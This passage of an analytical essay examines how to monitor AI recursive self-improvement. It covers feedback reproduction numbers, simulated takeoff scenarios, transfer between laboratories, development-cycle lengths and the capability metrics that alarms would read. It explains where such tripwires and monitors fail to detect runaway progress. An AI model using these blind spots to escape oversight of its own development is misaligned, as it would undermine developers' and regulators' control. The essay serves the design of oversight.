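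In the 37-year case the loop is already unstable, but no realistic record of benchmark results would show it. The growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the boundary, R = 1, so there is no jump when a system crosses it. An alarm triggered by visible acceleration will therefore go off late. The delay depends mostly on v and τ, which do not affect where the boundary lies.

Fast progress can also be stable. If v is 2 per year, costs fall by a factor of seven every year, but with R at 0.8, any lead would still fade. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depends on speed. As *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes it, AI must produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. The threshold may still be worth having, but it does not test for runaway feedback,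 because a company could meet it with R below 1, or have R above 1 for years without meeting it.

### Simulated paths to superintelligence

Burtsev simulated the model in several scenarios that differ only in a, the strength of feedback. The index starts at 0 in 2026 and can't exceed 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level competence, corresponds to 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to 0.8. These units are arbitrary and no longer correspond to logarithms of cost. The delay is half a year. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability grows, while hardening starts at 2 and rises without limit as the index approaches 1. The values of R in the table follow from Burtsev's formulas.

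| Scenario | a | R in 2026 | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

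The dates are illustrative. Burtsev chose the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with two expert surveys whose central dates were 2047 and 2050. There are no direct empirical estimates of gain, closure or hardening, and Burtsev picked values that would produce distinct kinds of behaviour. The scenarios illustrate what the model permits and aren't evidence of which path AI is on.

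An R below 1 is not a reliable sign of safety. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never gets above 0.18, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Feedback too weak to amplify a lead still speeds up progress, and the added progress accumulates.

Of the four feedback scenarios, only the weak supercritical one has R crossing 1 from below. R does so after a little under three years and falls back about five years later, well before AGI. Solving Burtsev's equations for this period shows that a monitor would have little to detect, because the speed of the index varies by less than 1 percent and a lead that one company held at the start would grow by less than 2 percent. The larger effects come later. When the system reaches superintelligence, AI is making research about nine times as productive as in 2026, although R is then only 0.3.

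In the two strongest scenarios, R is above 1 from the start, so they show what happens after R crosses 1 but not the crossing itself. In the rapid transition, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI. This is shorter than the delay before help from AGI-level systems takes effect, so pre-AGI systems drive the progress from AGI to superintelligence. A company that waited for AGI before looking for feedback would be too late.

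### How hardening ends an episode

R falls in every scenario because Burtsev assumes a limit, X, to what the current approach to AI can achieve. Direct work on improvements becomes less productive as the remaining distance shrinks:

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives σ = β/(X − x)

With X = 1 and β = 2, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 at AGI, 10 at superintelligence and 40 when the index reaches 0.95. The gain can't grow to match it, because closure never exceeds 1 and a is fixed. R therefore goes to zero near the limit, and any period of amplification must end, though the capability gained during it remains.

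This conclusion depends on the assumed shape of f. If σ stayed constant and g exceeded it, R would remain above 1 indefinitely. In Burtsev's account, a new architecture or training method could also raise the ceiling X. In the weak scenario, R has fallen to 0.75 at AGI. If a breakthrough then doubled X from 1 to 2, hardening would drop from 4 to 1.3 and R would rise to 2.2. Years of measurements showing steadily rising difficulty would not have predicted this jump, so a low R does not rule out a later rise above 1.

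In Burtsev's model, shortages of hardware and electricity limit which AI models a company can deploy but do not change R at a given level of capability. In a simulation where superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, a company with twice the computing power it needs at AGI runs short before reaching superintelligence, which delays its arrival. A monitor that tracks only deployed models could then show slowing progress while the software loop was still amplifying. In practice, computing power is less separate from the software loop, because having more of it could also let a company test more of its AI's ideas, which would raise χ.

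### Several laboratories, each below 1

Improvements also spread between laboratories, because researchers change jobs, read each other's papers, reuse software and sometimes have access to the same AI models. Burtsev represents this spread with a matrix K. The entry in row i and column j is the gain that an improvement at laboratory j produces at laboratory i, divided by the hardening that laboratory i faces. Each diagonal entry is a laboratory's own reproduction number.

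Consider two invented laboratories, A and B, with

K = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.4, 0.7]]

Two laboratories, A and B, each have an R of 0.7 and pass on gains to each other at a strength of 0.4. Suppose A makes an improvement worth 1 unit. In each later round, each laboratory gains 0.7 of its own gain from the previous round plus 0.4 of the other's.

| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
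| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

The total grows by 10 percent per round even though neither laboratory could sustain growth alone. This long-run growth factor, 1.1, is the spectral radius of K, the largest of its eigenvalues (here 1.1 and 0.3), and it replaces R for the network. Brouwer explains why epidemiologists use the same quantity when a disease circulates among several groups. Repeated multiplication by K brings any starting pattern closer to the one that grows fastest, here equal gains at both laboratories, and the spectral radius is that pattern's growth factor.

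Burtsev proves the network result only for instant transfer. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) proves a more general theorem that covers delayed transfer, even when the delays differ between links and change over time. As long as the delays are bounded, they do not affect whether a positive linear system is stable.

A monitor inside laboratory A would measure a gain that shrinks for two rounds and doesn't exceed its original size until the eighth. If it counted only improvements that A's own AI produced, it would report an R of 0.7 for as long as it ran. It could get the right answer by also counting the improvements that return through B. Each unit of improvement at A produces 0.4 at B, which grows to a total of 0.4/(1 − 0.7), or 1.33, as B's AI builds on it. B then returns 0.4 of that total, or 0.53, to A. Adding the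 direct 0.7 gives 1.23, which is above 1. Epidemiologists call this kind of figure a type reproduction number, and Brouwer describes its use for targeting a single group, such as vaccinating only young women against the human papillomavirus.

To stabilize the pair by weakening only its own internal loop, A would have to cut its figure from 0.7 to below 0.47. Reducing the transfer in both directions from 0.4 to below 0.3 would also stabilize the pair, without any change inside either laboratory. A larger network can be unstable with even weaker links. Five laboratories at 0.7, each receiving gains of 0.08 from each of the others, have a spectral radius of 1.02.

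Transfer between laboratories amplifies improvement only if it eventually comes back to the laboratory where it started. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train their own models on the answers. This is good evidence that capability passes between laboratories, but it documents flow in only one direction. If B gave nothing back to A in the two-laboratory example, the spectral radius would be 0.7. The loop would close if the other laboratories' published models or papers helped Anthropic's research.

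In Burtsev's network simulations, three open laboratories, each with a reproduction number below 1 but with strong transfer between them, go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories with little transfer between them take 6.1 years, even though one has a reproduction number of exactly 1. The open network has 20 percent less research effort and a longer delay (0.5 years against 0.3), so its stronger transfer must account for the difference. A third simulation has rival blocs with more effort, partial transfer and a delay of one year. It reaches AGI first, after 9 years, and takes another 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. The size of these differences again depends on invented numbers.

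Most existing assessments cover a single company each. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for OpenAI's own models, and METR's November 2026 report on acceleration covered Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. This is sensible if transfer is dangerous, but it prevents outsiders from combining several companies' figures into an estimate for the network. A regulator or shared monitor with confidential access to all the companies' figures could make that estimate.

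The members of the network can also be fields of research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link fields so that progress in one raises productivity in others. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. A monitor that tracks only software could miss feedback that runs through the other fields.

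### What the criterion takes for granted

Burtsev's R represents the research process with a single capability index, x. Suppose that half of the index reflects programming and half reflects choosing good experiments, and that experiments limit progress. A given rise in x would then affect research much more if it came from better choices of experiments than if it came from better programming. The gain g therefore has no single value until an analyst specifies which abilities improved.

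Hardening must also be positive for R to work as an alarm. If past discoveries make new ones easier, σ is negative, and so is R. With g = 0.2 and σ = −0.1, R is −2, so an alarm set at 1 would not go off, although p is 1.3. The difference g − σ would be a more reliable trigger because it does not have this problem.

The perturbation equation holds only while v, g and σ change slowly compared with the lead. Close to R = 1 the lead hardly changes, so the other quantities would have to stay almost constant for a very long time. At the peak of the weak supercritical scenario, a lead would take more than a century to double, but the episode is over in five years. R then shows whether a lead is growing or shrinking at that moment, but is a poor guide to its eventual size.

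The model also places the basic pace of research, r, outside the loop. Davidson and colleagues include an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. If better AI brings in revenue and the company spends it on computing power, r rises with x. Suppose g is 0.9 and σ is 1, so R is 0.9, and each rise of 0.01 in x raises r by 0.2 percent. The exponent for the whole process is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.1, so progress accelerates even though R is below 1. Burtsev's R can therefore correctly indicate that research feedback alone is too weak for a runaway, even when one is occurring that depends partly on money.

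Even with r constant, R can't be calculated from a growth curve alone. In the version without a delay, the speed depends only on g − σ. A loop with g = 0.5 and σ = 0.7 produces the same curve as one with g = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, but R is 0.71 in the first and 0.33 in the second. A monitor needs a separate, causal estimate of the gain, meaning how much more productive research becomes because the AI is better, with budgets, staff and everything else unchanged. A company might give some research teams an older model and comparable teams a newer one, compare the results, and trace how many of the extra improvements reach the next model. Burtsev acknowledges that existing evidence does not separate gain, closure and hardening. METR (2026), writing about the model of Cunningham and colleagues, calls the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

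## How the length of the development cycle limits what can be inferred

Even a perfect measurement of today's feedback would not show where it leads. Ord argues that the outcome depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to help produce the next. Equations such as dI/dt = a·I^p leave out this delay, so every gain in them speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a better model before that model can do any research.

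### Acceleration without a singularity

Even without a delay, growth that is faster than exponential need not end in a singularity, as Ord's example I·ln I showed. With A as the capability index, the equation is

dA/dt = A·ln A

To solve it, let x = ln A. The speed of x is dA/dt divided by A, which is ln A, or x itself. So x grows exponentially, and

A(t) = A(0)^(e^t)

If time is in years and A starts at 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Squaring the logarithm, a small change to the equation, brings the singularity back. Then dx/dt = x², and A becomes infinite after 1.44 years.

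The equation could describe real research. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to ln A because they learn from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A·ln A. Ord thinks this is plausible, but he would treat it as a minor possibility if time were continuous, because duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily outweigh the gain. When development happens in cycles, growth of this kind becomes the normal case.

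### Fitting infinitely many cycles into a finite time

Let A_n be the capability after n cycles, and let each cycle add an amount that depends on the current level:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 2, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after half a year. If capability instead grows in one-year cycles that each add A², it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after the ten cycles in a decade. The same holds for any fixed cycle length, however fast the gains grow, and for cycles of varying length that never get shorter than some positive minimum.

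A singularity therefore requires cycles that keep getting shorter. If T_n is the length of the nth cycle, Ord's theorem states that capability reaches a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite;
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue.

The proof has three cases. If the sum of the cycle lengths is infinite, only finitely many cycles have ended by any given date, so capability is still finite. If capability has a ceiling, infinitely many cycles can't take it higher. If the sum is finite and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many cycles end by the date the sum gives, and capability passes every finite level before then.

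The table applies the condition on cycle lengths to four sequences.

| Rule for the cycle length | First four cycles (years) | Total of all cycles | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| each half as long as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | at year 4 |
| 1/n² | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 1.64 years | at year 1.64 |
| 1/n | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | infinite | never |
| fixed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | infinite | never |

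The top row is Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model. In the 1/n row, the cycles also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years.

The size of the gains has surprisingly little influence on whether a singularity occurs. Adding one point to the index in each cycle is enough in the top two rows, while no finite gain per cycle is enough in the bottom two. In Ord's comparison, a loop whose nth cycle has length 1/n has no singularity even though each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, while a loop whose nth cycle has length 1/n^1.01 has one even though that cycle adds only 1/n to A.

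A falling doubling time does not establish that a singularity is coming. Suppose one company doubles capability in every cycle, and its cycles take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Another company's cycles always take six months, but capability grows twofold in the first, fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. Both companies have doubling times of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. If these patterns continue, the first company reaches a singularity after 12 months. The second company's capability is about 33,000 times its starting level after two years and remains finite at every later date.

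A model with a continuous flow of research gives a similar result. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a fixed delay D to a standard economic equation for research:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and λ is the percentage rise in the pace of research when research labour rises by 1 percent. The constants c and k set the pace and convert capability into labour. Without a delay, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, so a singularity occurs if λ is larger than β. With any fixed delay D, no singularity occurs, but when λ is larger than β, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by λ/β in every period of length D. For λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all of the AI's help arrives late, and Li and colleagues point out that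 it does not cover systems in which some help arrives instantly.

### What a finite record can establish

Suppose a company's last four development cycles took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each raised capability by 50 percent. If the cycle length keeps halving, capability will reach a singularity at month 24, six weeks after the last reading. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the next ones will take a month each, and capability will be about 11 times its starting level at month 24.5. The four readings are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which will happen.

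A reassuring record has the same limitation. Ten years of equal cycles would not rule out a singularity, because a new training method could then shorten the cycles. A singularity depends on the lengths of all future cycles or, in a continuous model, on the speed of improvement at every higher level of capability. A tripwire has readings only from the past, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless its designers assume a formula for future improvement.

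Ord's example of monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent shows how much the assumed formula matters. If the rate continues to rise by 10 percentage points a month, capability follows

A(t) = A(0)·e^(0.05t²)

with t in months. It is about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two. The growth exponent of this curve is 1 + 10/t², which is 2.1 after three months and 1.1 after ten. It never falls to 1, so a sufficiently precise monitor of the kind that Jafari and colleagues propose would report a runaway indefinitely, with no singularity ahead.

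The three readings even count against the usual singular curve. Under the power-law equation with p above 1, 1 divided by the growth rate falls by the same amount each month until it reaches zero at the singularity. For growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent, this figure is 10, 5 and 3.3. A straight line through the first two values reaches zero in the third month, so growth should have been infinite by then, but it was 30 percent. If we knew that growth followed a power law, we could reject these data as a poor fit. Otherwise, a later singularity remains possible.

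Near the boundary, even a very long record would help little. Cycle lengths of 1/n never produce a singularity and cycle lengths of 1/n^1.01 do, but after 12,000 cycles the lengths differ by only about 10 percent. Ord recommends looking at the growth exponent, how it is changing, and how far and how quickly developers could shorten the generation time.

Economic models supply a formula, but its parameters are uncertain. Li and colleagues assume a power law without delay and take the uncertainty in the ratio λ/β from a published 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74 percent probability that growth accelerates at all. If it does, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years. Applying the formula to an explosion is also an extrapolation. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers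 an intelligence explosion?*, economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

### Dangerous speed over the next year

A defender of tripwires can reply that a monitor only has to detect fast progress over a finite period, not predict infinite growth. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that years of advances happen within months or less. A monitor can check for this by comparing recent progress with the pace before automation.

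Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up supports this reply. The speed-up multiplies the constant a in the power-law equation by ten but leaves the exponent p unchanged, so the danger would show up in a simple measure of pace but not in the exponent. Pace is therefore the better trigger for a monitor meant to protect people, and the possibility of a singularity is secondary.

But a measure of pace detects faster progress only after it has begun. A warning a year ahead again needs a forecast, which depends on the generation time. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The third doubling then takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. They also say that frontier training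 runs can take three months or more. The later doublings would therefore have to come from improvements between runs, from much shorter runs, or from several doublings in a single run.

The delay can lengthen the timetable considerably. Chan and colleagues use the same values of λ and β as Li and colleagues. In the delayed equation, a system that has been doubling every 4.5 months and whose help arrives three months late takes about three years to increase its growth rate tenfold, roughly twice as long as without the delay. The delay therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the next few years. Burtsev's delay term likewise limits how fast a lead can grow.

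Chan and colleagues, who cite Ord's paper on this point, say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes would hold back progress. They mention two ways around long training runs. A company can improve the same model repeatedly after its initial training, and more efficient methods can reach a given level of capability with less training. They leave open how much either would help.

A known minimum length for the development cycle would limit how often gains can compound, but not how large each gain can be. If no cycle can take less than three months, at most four complete cycles fit into the next year. Over four cycles, capability would rise 16-fold if each cycle doubled it and 10,000-fold if each raised it tenfold. A forecast therefore needs estimates of both the number of cycles and the gain from each.

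### The phases of an explosion with a minimum cycle length

Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI agent redesigning the software around itself, probably run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. AI may shorten the slower loops a great deal, but each probably has some minimum length.

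If each cycle continues to raise capability by the same percentage, an explosion passes through several phases. The figures in the table are invented and assume a gain of 50 percent per cycle until the last phase, with the cycle shrinking from a year to a month.

| Phase | Cycle length | Growth per year | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 1.5-fold | 1 |
| AI takes over and shortens the cycle | 12 months down to 1 | rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold | above 1 |
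| Fully automated research at a steady pace | 1 month | 130-fold | 1 |
| Capability approaches a ceiling | 1 month | falls | below 1 |

Growth is faster than exponential only while the cycle is getting shorter. A curve fitted to this phase might point to a singularity that never comes, because the growth rate stops rising when the cycle reaches its minimum length. An alarm based on the growth exponent would go off during this phase and could then stop while capability was growing 130-fold a year. Any response to the alarm would therefore have to continue until the growth rate itself had fallen, even if the exponent had already returned to 1.

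Once the cycle length stops falling, growth becomes linear if each cycle adds a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage. The ceiling is also uncertain. Ord lists the limits of training data, neural networks and silicon chips, and of intelligence itself. Progress might stop at any of them, so the end of an explosion would not imply that AI had reached the limits of intelligence.

### Reporting generation times

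Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He singles out two: those for pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and those for later reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chan and colleagues propose broader standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, covering how much training runs and experiments slow progress, what share of research AI carries out, and the pace of improvement.

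Cycle lengths are easier to audit than the growth exponent or the reproduction number, because a company can read them from dated records without first measuring capability. But the company and its regulator would have to agree on when a cycle begins and ends. The length of a training run leaves out the time needed to find an improvement, test the finished model and start using it for research. The interval between public releases can be longer or shorter than the true cycle, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or work on several models at once.

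A single average would also hide the most important changes. If a company makes most of its progress through a six-month loop and a little through a one-week loop, the key change would be the one-week loop starting to produce a larger share. A useful report would list the main loops separately, with the time each takes, the progress it produces and the step that currently limits its speed. The limiting step matters most for forecasting, because a company that removes it can shorten its cycle abruptly, even if earlier dates showed no trend.

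## Choosing the capability measure that the monitor reads

A company can log its cycle lengths without measuring capability, but the growth exponent depends on a capability index. The choice of index can determine whether the alarm goes off. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by capability, the ranking would not establish how far apart they are. People can therefore describe the same progress as steady, exponential or explosive.

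### One improvement on several scales

Chess programs are a simple case. An Elo score is the logarithm of a program's playing strength. Ignoring draws, the ratio of two programs' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows a hypothetical program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points a year.

| Measure | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth exponent |
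|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo score | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,600 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Odds of winning | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1 |
| Games won | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% | 0, then negative |

Papers that describe chess AI as improving "only" linearly use the first row. If they used the second row, they could equally call the improvement exponential.

Reliability gives a more alarming example. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of its tasks right and gains 2 percentage points a year. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 25 after three years, once in 50 after four, and never after five. The average number of tasks per failure therefore becomes infinite in year five, with a growth exponent of exactly 2. An alarm that reads this number would go off, although only the last errors disappear in year five. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity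 that comes from the choice of measure.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. An index and its logarithm are similar, while tasks per failure and percent correct are not, because percent correct stops at 100. Switching between similar measures doesn't change whether a singularity occurs. Ord's theorem about cycle lengths also holds for all of them, since it requires only that capability grow without bound. But switching can change whether growth is super-exponential. An index that follows e^(t²) grows super-exponentially, while its logarithm follows t², which is slower than exponential.

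Whether a singularity lies ahead doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, but a monitor can make little use of this because no finite record can settle the question. A monitor could determine whether growth is accelerating now, but the answer would change with the scale. Its designers therefore need a reason to prefer one scale, such as that its unit matters in the research loop itself.

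### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in human working time. It is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a professional needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR had engineers attempt 228 tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI system on the tasks and fitted a curve:

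ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β·log₂(t)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the system's ability, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when the right side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If β is the same for every system, as in one version of the method, a steady rise in α doubles the horizon at regular intervals. So the exponential curve on METR's chart and a straight line on an ability scale can describe the same progress, as odds and Elo scores do.

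According to METR (2026), the horizon in the original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve relating task length to difficulty bend, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability had risen steadily, the horizon would have grown quickly over the easy range and more slowly afterwards, and a monitor could have wrongly reported a change in the self-improvement loop.

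The measure is also running out of tasks. The longest take people about 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR does not use the current set to estimate longer horizons. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Its public chart ends in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had reached about 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at 50 percent success, and that a threshold of 80 or 95 percent would leave plenty of room. But in November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

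Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon would have risen only from 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80 percent, because each month's curve is fitted to only two data points. Still, they suggest that the choice of threshold can change the growth rate as well as the level. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, likewise finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly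 from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

Part of the gap in level comes from the test tasks. METR acknowledges, as Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*, that a program can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that a mistake has severe consequences in few of them. Even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on such tasks. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so it could go to infinity without development cycles becoming much shorter.

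### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score with a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The fitted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Because many models have results on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score.

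The index can therefore outlast the tests it contains. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, can't rise much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI. Once models reach that level, the index relies on harder benchmarks to measure further progress, and it fails only if nobody writes them in time.

The points on Epoch AI's index, however, have no meaning outside it. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but any other pair of numbers would have fitted the data equally well. The growth exponent therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, as it does for the index of Jafari and colleagues. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier became 90 percent faster in April 2024. If the index rose from 120 to 140 during that speed-up, the exponent would be about 4. If every score were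 100 points lower, it would be 0.9.

The frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the slope at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a 90 percent interval of about 7 points, or half a year of progress. Growth in METR's horizon also sped up, by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI treats the two findings as consistent, but they are not entirely independent, since both depend heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, where reinforcement learning works best.

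A single model can look ordinary on one version of the index and exceptional on another. Marcus cites a chart on which Claude Mythos is not far off the trend of Epoch's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model, argues from Anthropic's internal version that the company made at least half a year of normal progress in two months. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic published its scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image. An outside monitor can't base an alarm on scores it can't recalculate or read accurately.

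### Measuring capability by the cost of research

METR's expenditure horizon measures capability in money, a unit that matters in the loop. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much improvement an AI agent and human researchers each achieve with the same budget. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well, counting wages, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

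METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1 percent speed-up costs roughly $2,500 when humans do the work. It then gave several AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The tested models are well behind the current ones, and METR tested them working alone, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers can now achieve with AI.

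The expenditure horizon has a natural zero and concerns research directly, but it can grow far more than the agent improves. Suppose people's progress is proportional to their budget, while an agent's grows with the square root of its budget. If the agent becomes 10 percent more productive at every budget, the horizon rises by 21 percent. If the agent's progress instead grows with the 0.9th power of its budget, the same 10 percent gain raises the horizon by 160 percent. Once the agent does even slightly better than people at every budget, the two progress curves no longer cross and the horizon is infinite. A rise in wages would also lengthen the horizon, even if the AI did not change. A monitor would do better to read the agent's whole curve, which shows the improvement it achieves at each budget, than the crossing point.

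Burtsev's proposed index also uses money, since it is based on the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks. Holding resource prices fixed prevents cheaper chips or lower wages from counting as capability. NanoGPT comes close to providing such a record for a single task. Its 33-fold speed-up in about two years is a rise of ln 33, or 3.5, on Burtsev's scale. People made nearly all of these improvements, so the rise is not evidence of feedback.

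Unlike percent correct, a cost-based index has no ceiling, because a task can always become cheaper. But its set of tasks becomes outdated, because the designers must leave out any task that nobody could complete at any price on the reference date. Such a task had an infinite cost, so including it would make the index infinite as soon as someone succeeded. The index therefore misses entirely new abilities, which is why Burtsev calls it a local coordinate for research capability instead of a universal measure of intelligence. A monitor could start a new set every year or two and measure old and new tasks side by side for a while to link the two records.

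### The dispute over perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits on AI based on perplexity, a much older measure. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually follow, and perplexity is e^loss. At a loss of 0.69, the perplexity is about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

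Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki argues for using this measure because benchmarks stop being informative within a few model generations, while loss on this code has remained informative since the early GPT models. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to the tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

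According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman backed the proposal when it appeared on November 22, 2026, and called on the industry to seek agreement on common limits. But the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

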